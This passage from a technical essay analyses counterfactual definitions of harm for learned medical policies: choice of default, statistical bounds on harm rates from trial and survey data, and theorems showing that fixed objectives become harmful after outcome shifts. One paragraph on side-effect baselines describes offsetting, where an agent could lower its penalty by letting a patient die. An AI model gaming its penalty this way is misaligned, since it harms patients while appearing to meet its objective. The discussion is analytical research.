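Another of their examples concerns the default utility. Bob has one dollar. Alice steals *K* dollars from him using his credit card, and his colleague Eve gives him *K* dollars out of pity. If the default is the one dollar he started with, Bob ends up no worse than the default, so the theft counts as harmless. To get a harm of *K*, we would have to set the default to at least 1 + *K*, which would mean that Bob should have expected to have more money when Alice steals more. Path-specific harm gives *K* directly if we ignore the theft's effect on Eve.

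Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024) responded in the journal version of *A Causal Analysis of Harm* with a simpler case related to the drowning soldier. An officer decides whether to order two soldiers to shoot a suspected enemy. One soldier is a spy who will shoot only if the order is not given, so the victim dies either way. If the officer gives the order, it sounds right to say that he caused the death. If he says nothing, this sounds much less plausible, although the causal structure is the same. Beckers and colleagues set this aside as an unsolved problem for theories of causation in general. That description is fair, but a program that used their definition would still classify the officer on the riverbank as causing harm.

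Beckers and colleagues object more strongly in the case of the stolen money. They think that saying Alice harmed Bob, even though he got his money back, confuses harm with blame. They treat harm as morally neutral, since even a forest fire can harm people. They separate harm from blame again in another variant of the golf clubs story, in which Eve plans to rob Bob but wouldn't dare if he were holding a club. Alice keeps her clubs and Eve robs him. Richens and colleagues say that Alice only failed to benefit Bob. Beckers and colleagues say that she harmed him, because her decision led to a robbery, but that she isn't necessarily to blame.

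The right choice depends partly on what the definition is for. An accident investigator might well want a neutral account of which events left someone worse off. The designer of a learned policy wants to know which actions to discourage, and penalizing everything that counts as harm on a neutral account would discourage Alice from keeping her own golf clubs. Beckers and colleagues' notion would need a further theory of blame to identify which actions to discourage. Richens and colleagues build some of that theory into the default action, but their critics complain that they never explain how to choose the default. The 2024 paper argues that there is little point in having a default if any action can be one.

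The two groups also disagree about the amount of computation required. The test of actual causation may require searching every set of variables that one could freeze. Ten such variables give 1,024 sets, and forty give more than a trillion. Deciding whether an action caused harm is at least as hard as the DP-complete problems, which nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. Richens and colleagues point out that doses and symptom scores can take any value in a range, so a program could not check every alternative even in a simple model of one drug.

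In 2022, Beckers and colleagues thought this was unlikely to matter in practice, because models of harm would have few variables. The 2024 version claims only that it won't matter for many applications, and suggests that policymakers simplify larger models first. Simplifying may work for a legal dispute over one crash, but it is less promising for a policy that must assess thousands of possible actions during training. Richens and colleagues' measure avoids the search, but it still requires a causal model and a default supplied by the user.

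### Policies that act repeatedly

A policy that treats a patient for months makes many decisions, and each one changes the situation for the next. Defining the default therefore means specifying what would have happened over the whole period. Researchers faced a similar problem when they tried to penalise an artificial agent's side effects, the unwanted changes it makes while pursuing its goal. They have considered several baselines for measuring those changes.

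The simplest baseline is the starting state, which compares the patient's condition now with their condition before the policy began. *What it means for an event to harm* (2024) defends a historical baseline of this general kind as part of a causal account of harm. This baseline is a problem for a learned policy because patients change on their own. Someone with an incurable disease gets worse every month, so the policy would seem to harm them even if nothing could have helped. A drug that makes a week of flu last three weeks would seem harmless, because the patient still ends up healthier than at the start. An agent penalized for every change also has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause.

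An inaction baseline compares the patient's condition with what it would have been if the policy had never done anything. This gives the right answer for the flu and the incurable disease, but it goes wrong after the policy has done some good. Suppose that on Monday the policy cures an infection that would have killed the patient by Wednesday, and on Friday it gives her a fatal drug. Without the policy she would already have been dead, so this baseline counts the drug as harmless. Penalizing every change from the baseline, good or bad, is even worse. The patient's survival is a change, so the policy could reduce its penalty by killing her, which researchers call offsetting.

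Step-by-step inaction compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything that has already happened. On Friday the patient is alive and well, so the fatal drug counts as harm. But an action's effects may take time to appear, so the comparison requires a forecast, which depends on what we assume the policy does next. If we assume it does nothing, then giving an anaesthetic that stops a patient's breathing during ordinary surgery counts as harm, because the anaesthetic is fatal unless a ventilator follows. Leaving the ventilator off once the patient is unconscious counts as harmless, because it is inaction.

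Richens and colleagues instead suggest using standard care as the default at every step. They think medicine suits this approach, because patients with a particular history often receive a standardised treatment. If a patient in state *s* receives action *a* and moves to state *s*′, the harm at that step is

*h*(*a*, *s*, *s*′) = Σ *P*(*S*′₀ = *s*″ | *a*, *s*, *s*′) × max{0, *R*(0, *s*, *s*″) − *R*(*a*, *s*, *s*′)},

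where *R* is the reward for that step and *S*′₀ is the state that standard care would have led to. Standard care for an anaesthetised patient includes ventilation, so leaving the ventilator off now counts as harm.

The formula can still miss delayed harm because it compares only one step at a time. Suppose standard care gives a patient a reward of 5 a day for ten days. A new drug gives 6 on the first day but damages the kidneys, so the patient gets only 2 a day from then on, even on standard care. The drug does better than standard care on the first day, and the policy gives standard care on every later day, so the measured harm is zero, although the patient's total reward has fallen from 50 to 24. A policy that looks ahead would still avoid the drug because of the lost reward, but it would not give the loss any extra weight as harm. The designer could fix this by making the first day's reward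 reflect the patient's long-term prospects, which requires a good forecast.

### Who chooses the default?

Neither group offers a general rule for choosing the default. Richens and colleagues leave the choice to the practitioner, and Beckers and colleagues say reasonable people can disagree. The people who choose may also have a stake in the answer. Beckers and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses a program to look for tumours in brain scans. The program is more accurate than human doctors overall, but it misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family compares this with what would have happened if a human had read the scan, and says the hospital harmed the patient. The hospital argues that using the program is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes that were possible under that policy.

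Standard care can itself be harmful, so it may not be a neutral compromise, even though neither side invented it for the dispute. Suppose the guidelines recommend treatment 2. The table shows the share of patients each option harms under each default, using the same model of the two treatments as before.

| Default | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0% | 0% | 10% |
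| Treatment 1 | 30% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 40% | 16% | 0% |

If treatment 2 is the default, continuing to use it counts as harming nobody, while switching to treatment 1 harms 16% of patients. Both drugs have the same survival rate, so a policy chosen to avoid harm would keep treatment 2, even for the allergic patients it kills. A default based on what doctors currently do, even if that is a mixture of treatments, can preserve existing mistakes in the same way.

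Richens and colleagues consider a doctor who follows such a guideline and whose patient dies of an allergic reaction. They recommend no treatment as the default, because the question is whether the drug was harmful rather than whether the doctor broke the rules. This default shows the harm done by treatment 2, but it also means that a policy of leaving every patient untreated would count as harmless, even though half of them would die.

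## What can data reveal about how many people are harmed?

The harm rates in the last table come from a causal model that specifies how many patients are robust, resistant or allergic. A hospital would have only its records and perhaps data from a randomised trial. Even when the agreed default is no treatment, these data are usually consistent with a range of harm rates.

Suppose a trial of treatment 2 were infinitely large, with no sampling error. The hospital would know that exactly 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive with the drug. Let *h* be the share of patients the drug kills. They would all have survived untreated, so the "always survives" group is the rest of the 50%, or 50% − *h*. The other treated survivors are the patients the drug saves, who make up 30% + *h*. That leaves 20% − *h* who never survive. None of these shares can be negative, so *h* can be anything from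 0% to 20%, the same range as before. More patients wouldn't narrow the range, because the hospital sees only one of each patient's two outcomes.

The same reasoning works for any pair of survival rates. If *p*₀ is the survival rate without treatment and *p*₁ is the rate with it, then

max{0, *p*₀ − *p*₁} ≤ harm rate ≤ min{*p*₀, 1 − *p*₁}.

The lower bound applies when treatment reduces survival. If survival falls by 10 percentage points, the treatment must kill at least 10% of patients. The upper bound holds because anyone the treatment kills would survive without it and dies with it. These patients can't outnumber either the untreated survivors or the treated deaths. This can be reassuring when deaths are rare, since a treatment kills at most 1% of patients if only 1% of treated patients die. But treatments 1 and 2 have the same survival rates, so the range is 0% to 20% for both.

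### Narrowing the range with recorded facts

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, worked out how much researchers can narrow this range if they know other facts about each person. They apply the formula separately to each group of people who share the same recorded facts, *X*, and then average the results:

*E*[max{0, *p*₀(*X*) − *p*₁(*X*)}] ≤ harm rate ≤ *E*[min{*p*₀(*X*), 1 − *p*₁(*X*)}].

Kallus proves that these bounds are sharp: every value between them is compatible with the data, so no analysis of the same data can narrow the range without further assumptions. The result holds for randomised trials, and for observational data if the recorded variables account for every common cause of treatment and outcome.

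With the blood test for robustness described earlier, the range collapses to a single value for each treatment:

| Patients | Survival untreated | Survival on treatment 1 | Harm rate of treatment 1 | Survival on treatment 2 | Harm rate of treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust (half) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Not robust (half) | 0% | 60% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Everyone | 50% | 80% | 0% | 80% | 10% |

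For robust patients on treatment 2, the lower bound on the share harmed is 100% − 80% = 20%. The upper bound is also 20%, the share who die on the drug. An ordinary subgroup analysis would reveal the danger without these bounds, since it would show the same 20-point drop.

Kallus also proves that data can determine the harm rate if and only if, in practically every group of people with the same recorded facts, at least one of the two options would give everyone the same outcome. The blood test meets this condition because, without treatment, all robust patients survive and all others die. A perfect allergy test would also meet it for treatment 2, because on the drug all allergic patients die and all others survive. A test for something unrelated to either outcome would leave the range at 0% to 20%.

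Real tests are rarely perfect. Suppose half of patients test positive for robustness, and 90% of those who test positive are robust, compared with 10% of those who test negative. The bounds are then 0% to 7% for treatment 1 and 5% to 15% for treatment 2. The hospital still wouldn't know either harm rate exactly, but it would know that at least one in twenty patients would die with treatment 2 and live without treatment. The uncertainty comes from unmeasured differences between people. In a simulation by Kallus, the range of possible harm rates shrank from 0–50% to exactly 25% as the recorded facts became better at predicting outcomes.

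The lower bound is above zero only if the treatment lowers the average outcome of some group that can be identified from the records, so when trial data prove that a treatment harms people, subgroup effects also show the harm. Kallus shows that if a policy gives each group the option with the better average outcome, the lower bound is always zero compared with giving each group the other option. The data can therefore never prove that such a policy harms anyone, but they can rarely rule it out, because the upper bound is usually above zero. Some researchers have designed policies that use the upper bound to limit harm.

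### Job counselling in France

Kallus applied the bounds to an experiment by the economists Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Marc Gurgand. The experiment covered 43,977 job seekers at 216 French employment offices, according to *Estimating treatment-effect heterogeneity across sites, in multi-site randomized experiments with few units* (2024). The researchers randomly assigned them to the standard service, intensive counselling from the public employment service, or intensive counselling from a private company.

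Suppose the government replaced private counselling with public counselling. Kallus counts someone as harmed if they would have found work within six months under the private programme but not under the public one. The change has a slightly positive average effect, so a policymaker might approve it, especially if it saved money.

Without any facts about the job seekers, the lower bound on the harm rate is zero. Kallus then added the facts he had used in *Treatment Effect Risk* (2022), including education, gender, region, reason for unemployment and risk of long-term unemployment. The lower bound and the bottom of its confidence interval both rose above zero. The same happened for a change from the standard service to either kind of counselling. Kallus concludes that each change must harm some people, which the average effects could not show.

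A computer that searches through enough groups could find some that did worse by chance. Kallus guards against this by splitting the data. A program uses one part to learn to predict who would lose from the change, then estimates the effect on the people it picks out in another part. If it picks the wrong people, the estimated lower bound tends to be too low rather than too high. This works well here because the researchers assigned the programmes at random, so they know each person's chance of receiving each one.

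The finding is still modest. Kallus calls the recorded facts "somewhat uninformative", and the bounds don't identify who loses. The results also concern offers of counselling rather than counselling itself. Only 32% of those assigned to the public programme and 43% of those assigned to the private one enrolled.

### Adding data on what people choose

Mueller and Pearl show in *Personalized Decision Making* that data on people's own choices can reveal more about harm than a trial alone. Suppose that in a trial, 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug might do nothing, or it might save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. Now suppose a survey finds that when patients choose for themselves whether to take the drug, everyone survives. The patients who died on the drug in the trial must be people who would have chosen to avoid it, and the survey shows that such people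 survive without it. So the drug kills 10% of patients, although its average effect on survival is zero.

Their main example is an invented drug for a deadly disease. In the trial, it raises survival from 21% to 49% for both men and women (48.9% for women, before rounding). In a later survey, 70% of each sex choose to take the drug. The survival rate is 70% both for men who take it and for men who don't. Among women, 27% of those who take it survive, compared with 70% of those who don't.

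For men, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Men who avoid the drug and survive make up 30% × 70% = 21% of all men.
2. In the trial, 21% of men survive without the drug. The avoiders account for all of these survivors, so every man who chooses the drug would have died without it.
3. Men who choose the drug and survive make up 70% × 70% = 49% of all men.
4. In the trial, 49% of men survive with the drug. The choosers account for all of them, so every man who avoids the drug would have died on it.

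The same steps for women give a very different result:

| Group | Share of their sex | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who choose the drug | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Men who avoid it | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Women who choose the drug | 70% | 27% | 0% |
| Women who avoid it | 30% | 100% | 70% |

The drug saves 49% of men and kills 21%. It saves 28% of women and kills none. The trial alone would have shown only that the drug kills between 0% and 21% of each sex.

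This works for the same reason the blood test does. A person's choice acts as another recorded fact, and each row of the table contains a 0% or a 100%, which is Kallus's condition for determining the harm rate. Choices usually make causal effects harder to estimate, because people who choose a drug differ from people who avoid it. Here those differences help because they reflect hidden facts about how each person would respond.

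A subgroup effect would again reveal the danger. The drug lowers survival by 70 points among men who would avoid it, so a doctor who gave the drug only to men who wanted it would raise men's survival from 49% to 70%. The 21-point difference is also a lower bound on the harm rate. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) shows that a difference in average outcomes between two policies can be a lower bound on harm.

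The method requires the trial and the survey to represent the same population. It also assumes that a drug has the same effect on a person whether they choose it or a researcher assigns it. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that real trials recruit patients by strict health criteria, and that taking part can create fears and expectations that affect how people respond.

They also chose their figures to give exact answers. Watson and Beckers keep the trial results but imagine another survey, in which 40% of those who choose the drug survive and 47% of those who avoid it do. The harm rate could then be anything from 0% to 16%, only slightly narrower than the range from the trial alone. Dawid and Senn, who give a similar example in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, regard exact answers as very unusual.

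### Assuming that a treatment never harms

Researchers sometimes narrow the range by assuming monotonicity, which here means that the treatment kills nobody who would have lived without it. The share of people the treatment saves then equals its average effect. This assumption is useful for measuring benefit but not harm, because it sets harm to zero. In the running example, monotonicity holds for treatment 1 but not for treatment 2, although their trial results are the same.

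Survey data can sometimes disprove the assumption that a drug harms nobody. If the assumption is true, the survival rate when people choose for themselves must lie between the trial's survival rates without the drug and with it. In Mueller and Pearl's example, 70% of men survive when they choose, which is above both trial rates, so the drug must harm some of them. The rate for women is 40%, which lies between their trial rates of 21% and 49%. However, passing this test doesn't prove that a drug is harmless. Watson and Beckers's survey also passes it, with an overall survival rate of 42%, but is compatible with a harm rate of up to 16%.

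Watson and Beckers propose a weaker assumption for cases where chance plays a part in each person's outcome. They suppose that the drug never lowers anyone's probability of survival, though a particular person may still be unlucky. With their survey, the possible harm rates are:

| Data and assumptions | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| Trial only | 0% to 21% |
| Trial and survey | 0% to 16% |
| Trial and survey, if the drug never lowers anyone's chance of survival | 0% to 11.5% |
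| Trial and survey, if the drug never kills anyone who would have lived | 0% |

The weaker assumption leaves some possible harm because the two potential outcomes are like separate coin tosses. Even if the drug raises someone's chance of survival, they could die with it when they would have lived without it. Whether the drug harmed them depends on how harm is defined, and more data would not settle that.

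### Which scores can researchers estimate?

A designer may not need to know the harm rate itself, since choosing between policies requires only the difference in their average scores.

As Koch and Imai proved, data of the kind a randomised trial provides always determine this difference if and only if the loss is additive. For a decision *d* and potential outcomes *y*₀, *y*₁ and so on, an additive loss has the form

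*c*(*y*₀, *y*₁, …) + *w*₀(*d*, *y*₀) + *w*₁(*d*, *y*₁) + ….

The *c* term is the same whatever the decision, so it cancels when we compare policies. We can determine each policy's expected loss, rather than just the difference between two policies' losses, only if we can also write the loss without the *c* term.

A short calculation shows why giving extra weight to killing breaks this condition. Suppose the designer deducts *k* points for killing a patient who would have lived, and one point for failing to save a patient the drug would have saved. If *h* is the harm rate and *b* is the share of people the drug would save, then treating everyone instead of nobody changes the expected loss by

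*kh* − *b*.

The average treatment effect, *t*, equals *b* − *h*, so we can replace *b* with *h* + *t*:

(*k* − 1)*h* − *t*.

If *k* is 1, the unknown harm rate *h* cancels out and only the average effect matters. For any other *k*, the result depends on *h*. Suppose killing a patient counts three times as much as failing to save one (*k* = 3). Treatment 2 has an average effect of 0.3, so using it changes the expected loss by 2*h* − 0.3. This is −0.3 if the drug kills nobody and +0.1 if it kills 20% of patients, so we can't tell from the trial whether to use it. The drug is worth giving only if it kills fewer than 15% of patients.

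This form also explains why an additive loss can do more than an ordinary one only when there are three or more options. An ordinary loss can already account for the outcomes under the two options being compared, but an additive loss can also account for what would have happened under a third.

Koch and Imai's example of the judge who can release, supervise or detain an arrestee shows which kinds of harm this includes. Two concerns might affect the decision:

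- **Harm to the arrestee.** The judge may detain someone who would have committed no crime if released. Detention is a known burden, so the only missing fact is how that person would have behaved after release. This concern fits an additive loss.
- **Harm to the public.** The judge may release someone who commits a crime that supervision would have prevented. To count these cases, we need to know how the same person would behave under both release and supervision. This concern does not fit.

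A similar contrast arises in medicine. Suppose a hospital wants to avoid operating on patients whom tablets would have cured. The operation is a burden for everyone who has it, and a trial of the tablets shows how many people they cure. But if the hospital wants to give extra weight to deaths the operation causes, it needs to know which patients who die would have lived without it.

Trial data can therefore support a rule against needlessly imposing known burdens. They generally can't support a rule that treats killing as worse than failing to save, unless researchers measure more facts or make further assumptions. One such assumption is monotonicity, which here means that the drug never kills anyone who would have lived without it. This would solve the statistical problem when there are only two possible outcomes, such as life and death, because Koch and Imai prove that every loss is then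 additive. But it would also rule out the very deaths that the rule treats as worse.

### Estimating harm through separate causal routes

Path-specific harm is even harder to estimate. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds for the share of people a treatment harms through each of two routes, direct and indirect. For a drug that treats a disease but also causes toxicity, the direct effect is what the drug would do if toxicity stayed at its untreated level, and the indirect effect is what the added toxicity does.

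Benefit through one route can cancel harm through the other. In one example, half of patients would be well without the drug, ill if they took it without its added toxicity, and well if they took it with the toxicity. The other half would be ill without the drug, well if they took it without the toxicity, and ill if they took it with the toxicity. The drug changes nobody's final outcome, so its total harm rate is 0%. But it harms the first half directly and the second half indirectly, through toxicity, so the harm rate is 50% for each route.

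Researchers can't observe anyone who takes the drug but has the toxicity they would have had without it. To estimate how such people would fare, Yan and colleagues assume that no unrecorded factor affects both toxicity and health. Randomising the drug doesn't guarantee this, because it doesn't randomise toxicity. Even if the assumption holds, the coupling remains unknown, so the result is still a range.

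The bounds also work for outcomes that come in degrees, such as a health score. Suppose 30% of people score 50 or less with treatment and 20% do without it. At least 10% of people must then score lower because of the treatment. Researchers repeat this comparison at every possible score and use the largest difference as the lower bound. The largest difference in the other direction is the smallest share of people who must have benefited, and researchers subtract it from 100% to get the upper bound. As in Kallus's method, they do this separately for each group of people with the same recorded facts and then average the results.

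Yan and colleagues applied this method to Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that randomly offered families vouchers to move to neighbourhoods with less poverty. Earlier studies had found that the programme improved adults' mental health on average. The researchers measured psychological distress and treated neighbourhood poverty as the indirect route:

| Route | Estimated bounds on the harm rate | Range allowing for sampling error |
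|---|---|---|
| Direct | 32% to 46% | 27% to 54% |
| Through neighbourhood poverty | 4% to 94% | 0% to 97% |
| Total | 34% to 48% | 31% to 52% |

On these figures, the offer of a voucher worsened the mental health of at least 27% of adults through routes other than neighbourhood poverty. The data provide almost no information about harm through neighbourhood poverty.

The 27% figure counts any increase in distress, however small, so it doesn't mean that the vouchers seriously harmed a quarter of adults. It also depends on the assumption about unrecorded factors. A parent's poor health, for example, might affect both where the family lives and how distressed the parent becomes. The total harm rate doesn't need that assumption, because the researchers offered the vouchers at random.

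The lower bound on direct harm also depends on the statistical method, and a simpler method gave 12% instead of 32%. Yan and colleagues prefer their own method, which was more accurate in simulations, but the gap between the two methods was much smaller in those simulations. Their evidence that the vouchers harmed some adults is therefore stronger than their evidence about how many were harmed.

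## When does a learned policy become harmful after its environment changes?

A policy can become harmful because it is out of date. Suppose 19% of patients are allergic to treatment 2 when a hospital trains its policy, and the policy chooses treatment 2 because its survival rate is slightly higher than treatment 1's. If the allergic share later rises to 40%, survival on treatment 2 falls from 81% to 60%, and the share of patients who die from it but would have lived untreated rises from 9.5% to 20%. The hospital can see the extra deaths. If it runs a new trial and retrains the policy on the results, the policy will switch to treatment 1.

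Retraining works in this case because the change lowers a survival rate. Richens and colleagues argue that other changes make policies harmful "even if they are allowed to re-train". They base this argument on their Theorems 3 and 4.

### What the theorems claim

Both theorems are about factual objectives. A designer chooses a score *J*(*a*, *x*, *y*) for outcome *y* after action *a* in context *x*, and the policy picks the action with the highest average score:

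Σ *P*(*y* | *a*, *x*) × *J*(*a*, *x*, *y*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. The score could be survival, cost or a reward learned from doctors' feedback. The environment affects the average only through *P*(*y* | *a*, *x*), which is how often each outcome follows each action in each context. If two environments have the same outcome rates, every action has the same average score in both.

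An outcome shift changes the equation or the noise that produces outcomes, while the available actions, the designer's score and the patients' preferences stay the same. The shift may change the outcome rates, as the rise in allergies did, but it doesn't have to.

An action is strictly harmful only if some alternative gives at least the same expected utility with less expected harm. Anyone with even the slightest extra aversion to harm would reject such an action. Treatment 2 is not strictly harmful when its survival rate is 81%, because no alternative matches that rate.

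Richens and colleagues extend the term "strictly harmful" from actions to policies and objectives. A policy is strictly harmful if it has any chance of taking a strictly harmful action. An objective is strictly harmful in a given environment if at least one policy that maximises it is strictly harmful. So when two actions tie for the highest average score, the objective is strictly harmful if either action is.

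The theorems also require a condition called outcome dependence, under which no action's worst outcome is at least as good as another action's best. Suppose survival is worth 1, death is worth 0, and a drug's side effects subtract 0.2. A treated patient gets 0.8 or −0.2 and an untreated patient gets 1 or 0, so the ranges overlap and the better choice depends on how well the drug works. If the side effects subtract 1.5, a treated patient gets −0.5 at best, which is worse than the 0 an untreated patient gets at worst. The condition excludes only cases like this, where choosing between the actions requires no data.

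With these definitions, the theorems say:

- **Theorem 3.** If the user's utility is outcome dependent for the default and one other action, then there is an outcome shift after which maximising that utility is strictly harmful.
- **Theorem 4.** If it is outcome dependent for the default and two other actions, then for every factual objective there is an outcome shift after which that objective is strictly harmful.

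Theorem 3 concerns an agent that pursues exactly what the user wants, leaving harm aside. Theorem 4 is more surprising because it covers objectives designed to discourage harm.

### Proving Theorem 3

The proof of Theorem 3 constructs a shift that makes the drug and the default equally good on average. Suppose half of patients survive without treatment and, after the shift, half survive with the drug, but not necessarily the same half. If the two outcomes are independent, the drug saves 25% of patients and kills another 25%.

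No treatment is the default, so its harm is zero. The drug has the same survival rate but does more harm, so giving it is strictly harmful. An agent that maximises survival is indifferent between the two, so giving everyone the drug is one of its optimal policies, which is enough to make the objective strictly harmful.

Side effects change only the survival rate at which the drug and no treatment are equally good. If side effects lower the drug's value by 0.2, that rate is 70%, because 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, the value of no treatment.

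### A shift that no data can reveal

The running example of the two treatments illustrates the main idea behind Theorem 4.

In the original model, treatment 1 fails only for patients who carry a resistance factor (*Q* = 1) and are not robust to the disease (*R* = 0):

*Y*₁ = 1 − (1 − *R*)*Q*.

These patients make up 20% of the total, and they would all have died untreated. Now suppose the equation changes to

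*Y*₁ = 1 − *RQ*.

The patients who die on treatment 1 are now those who carry the factor and are robust. They also make up 50% × 40% = 20% of the total, but they would all have survived without treatment. The only change is that the drug now cures the patients who used to resist it and kills robust patients who carry the same factor.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with no treatment | 50% | 50% |
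| Survival on treatment 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Survival on treatment 2 | 80% | 80% |
| Harm rate of treatment 1 | 0% | 20% |
| Harm rate of treatment 2 | 10% | 10% |

Treatment 2 was the strictly harmful option before the shift, and treatment 1 is strictly harmful after it.

The earlier objective that takes half a point off for each death after treatment 2 led the policy to use treatment 1. After the shift, the scores are still 0.8 for treatment 1, 0.7 for treatment 2 and 0.5 for no treatment, so the policy keeps using treatment 1, which now kills one patient in five who would have lived untreated.

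Retraining on new data doesn't help, because the survival rates haven't changed, and even an unlimited randomised trial would give the same three rates. A different penalty could make the policy choose treatment 2, but that policy would have been strictly harmful before the shift. If the two drugs had equal scores, the objective would be strictly harmful both before and after the shift. Any factual objective that uses one of these drugs is therefore strictly harmful in at least one of the two environments.

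The general proof doesn't rely on genes. Richens and colleagues start from a model in which a patient's outcomes with and without a drug are independent, then move some patients between the four response types. For treatment 1, moving *d* percentage points gives:

| | Lives on treatment 1 | Dies on treatment 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lives untreated** | 40% − *d* | 10% + *d* | 50% |
| **Dies untreated** | 40% + *d* | 10% − *d* | 50% |
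| **Total** | 80% | 20% | 100% |

The totals are the survival rates, which don't depend on *d*. The harm rate is 10% plus *d* percentage points, where *d* is −10 in the model before the shift and 10 in the model after it. The harm rate therefore rises from 0% to 20%, and the share of patients the drug saves also rises by 20 points, from 30% to 50%. Because the average effect is benefit minus harm, a shift can increase harm without changing the survival rates only if it increases benefit by the same amount.

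### Records and feedback that might reveal the shift

The hospital could detect this particular shift with more detailed records. If it had a blood test for robustness, it would see survival on treatment 1 fall from 100% to 60% among robust patients and rise from 60% to 100% among the rest. A retrained policy would leave robust patients untreated and give treatment 1 to everyone else, and every patient would survive.

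The theorem still applies to a hospital with the blood test, because the test result becomes part of the context. A further shift could make survival uncertain among robust patients, whether treated or not, and the coupling within that group would then be unknown. Better records reduce the number of shifts that can go undetected, but they would remove the problem only if they could be used to predict patients' outcomes almost perfectly.

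Richens and colleagues apply the theorem to an AI assistant that manages a patient's treatment, tests and lifestyle. It learns from the patient and from clinicians, who penalise actions that seem harmful compared with standard treatment rules. The assistant appears safe and is widely deployed. The theorem implies that some shift in its environment would lead it to choose needlessly harmful treatments, even after full retraining.

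This conclusion assumes that the clinicians' scoring stays fixed. They might discover how treatment 1 now kills people, perhaps from laboratory work, and start penalizing those deaths more heavily. The assistant would then learn to avoid treatment 1, but the clinicians would have changed the objective, using knowledge that wasn't in the survival rates. Such a correction is consistent with the theorem, which is that no single scoring rule, chosen in advance, works in every environment.

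### How much depends on exact ties?

The two theorems prove that a harmful shift exists, but neither assigns a probability to any shift. The shift in the example requires treatment 1 to start killing robust patients at exactly the rate it starts curing others. Most real changes would probably change some average, as the rise in allergies did, and a hospital that kept collecting data could notice.

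Theorem 3 is especially fragile because it depends on an exact tie in expected utility. A strictly harmful action must have an alternative with at least the same expected utility, and an agent that maximises expected utility never takes an action when an alternative has more, so it can take a strictly harmful action only when the two are equal. For example, if treatment 1 had a survival rate of 80.1% after the shift, giving it would no longer be strictly harmful.

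Per thousand patients, treatment 1 would produce one more survivor than treatment 2 but kill 100 more people who would have lived untreated. Anyone who gives much extra weight to killing would reject that exchange, although it falls outside the strict definition. That definition lets Richens and colleagues avoid choosing how much weight harm should have, but it also makes Theorem 3 depend on a coincidence.

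When there is only one alternative to the default, choosing the default whenever the two are tied avoids even the coincidence. The policy then gives the drug only if it has strictly higher expected utility, so no alternative matches it and giving it isn't strictly harmful. A designer could build this rule into a factual objective by adding a tiny bonus for the default, though the policy would then give up equally tiny improvements. Theorem 4 needs a third action because the rule prevents strict harm when there are only two. When two drugs tie with each other and both beat the default, favouring the default doesn't determine which drug to use.

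Objectives that depart from the user's utility can be strictly harmful even without a tie. For example, under the half-point penalty, the same shift in treatment 1 might happen while treatment 2 improves to a survival rate of 85%. Treatment 2 then scores 0.85 − 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.775, which is still less than treatment 1's 0.8, so the policy uses treatment 1. Treatment 2 would save five more patients in every hundred and do less harm, since it can't kill more than the 15% of patients who die on it, while treatment 1 kills 20%, all of whom would otherwise have lived. Small changes in these rates wouldn't change this conclusion.

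### An objective that escapes Theorem 4

Theorem 4 as stated is too strong. One counterexample is a score that gives 1 point for the default action and 0 for anything else, whatever happens to the patient. This score depends only on the action and the context, so it is a factual objective. The policy that maximises it always takes the default. Since the default has zero expected harm in every environment, no alternative can do less harm, and the policy is never strictly harmful.

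The proof doesn't cover this case because it compares only the two non-default actions, or one of them with a random mixture of the other and the default. It shows that an objective can't always rank those options correctly, but not that the objective would rank either of them above the default.

A weaker version of the theorem survives, although Richens and colleagues don't state it. With survival as the utility, it extends their argument as follows:

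1. Take any environment in which the objective gives treatment 1 the highest average score, and in which some but not all patients survive, both on treatment 1 and untreated.
2. Shift treatment 2's survival rate to match treatment 1's. The scores for treatment 1 and no treatment stay the same, so one of the two drugs still has the highest score.
3. Change the coupling so that the drug with the highest score kills as many people as possible who would have lived untreated, while the other drug kills as few as possible. No survival rate changes, so no score changes.
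4. The two drugs now have the same survival rate, but the one the policy uses does more harm. The objective is strictly harmful.

If 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive on either drug, the drug in use harms 20% of patients and the other harms nobody. In general, the drug in use has the highest harm rate that the survival rates allow, and the other drug has the lowest. These harm rates differ whenever both survival rates are strictly between 0% and 100%.

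If a factual objective ever uses an active treatment with uncertain results when a second active treatment could offer equal utility, then some shift makes that objective strictly harmful. This result is narrower than Theorem 4, but it covers almost any objective that a hospital would want. The objective that always takes the default avoids strict harm only by treating nobody. A fixed factual score therefore can't guarantee that a useful policy is never strictly harmful.

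### The advantage of knowing the new causal model

Richens and colleagues propose an objective that subtracts a penalty for counterfactual harm from the user's utility, and prove that this objective is not strictly harmful in any environment. With a penalty of one point per unit of harm, treatment 1 scores 0.8 before the shift and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the policy uses treatment 1. After the shift, treatment 1 scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and treatment 2 still scores 0.7, so the policy correctly switches to treatment 2.

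But the agent can calculate the new penalty only if someone gives it the new causal model. The survival rates haven't changed, so it couldn't have learned from them that treatment 1 now kills robust patients. If it kept the old model, it would still calculate a harm of zero for treatment 1 and keep using it. The comparison with factual objectives is therefore uneven, because both agents get the new data but only the one that penalises harm also gets the new causal model.

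Once the causal model is fixed, the formula for harm depends only on the action, the context and the outcome. Before the shift, the penalty is 0.5 for a death after treatment 2 and zero for a death after treatment 1, as in the factual objective with the half-point penalty. After the shift, every patient who dies after treatment 1 would otherwise have lived, so the penalty for such a death rises from 0 to 1. The counterfactual objective is thus a factual one whose scores change whenever the causal model changes.

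The proposal is still useful because it gives designers a way to revise the scores when the causal model changes, which a fixed score doesn't. But the difficult part becomes obtaining the model rather than choosing an objective. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their results take the model as given, an assumption they call "unlikely to be valid in complex domains".

### Do robust agents learn causal models anyway?

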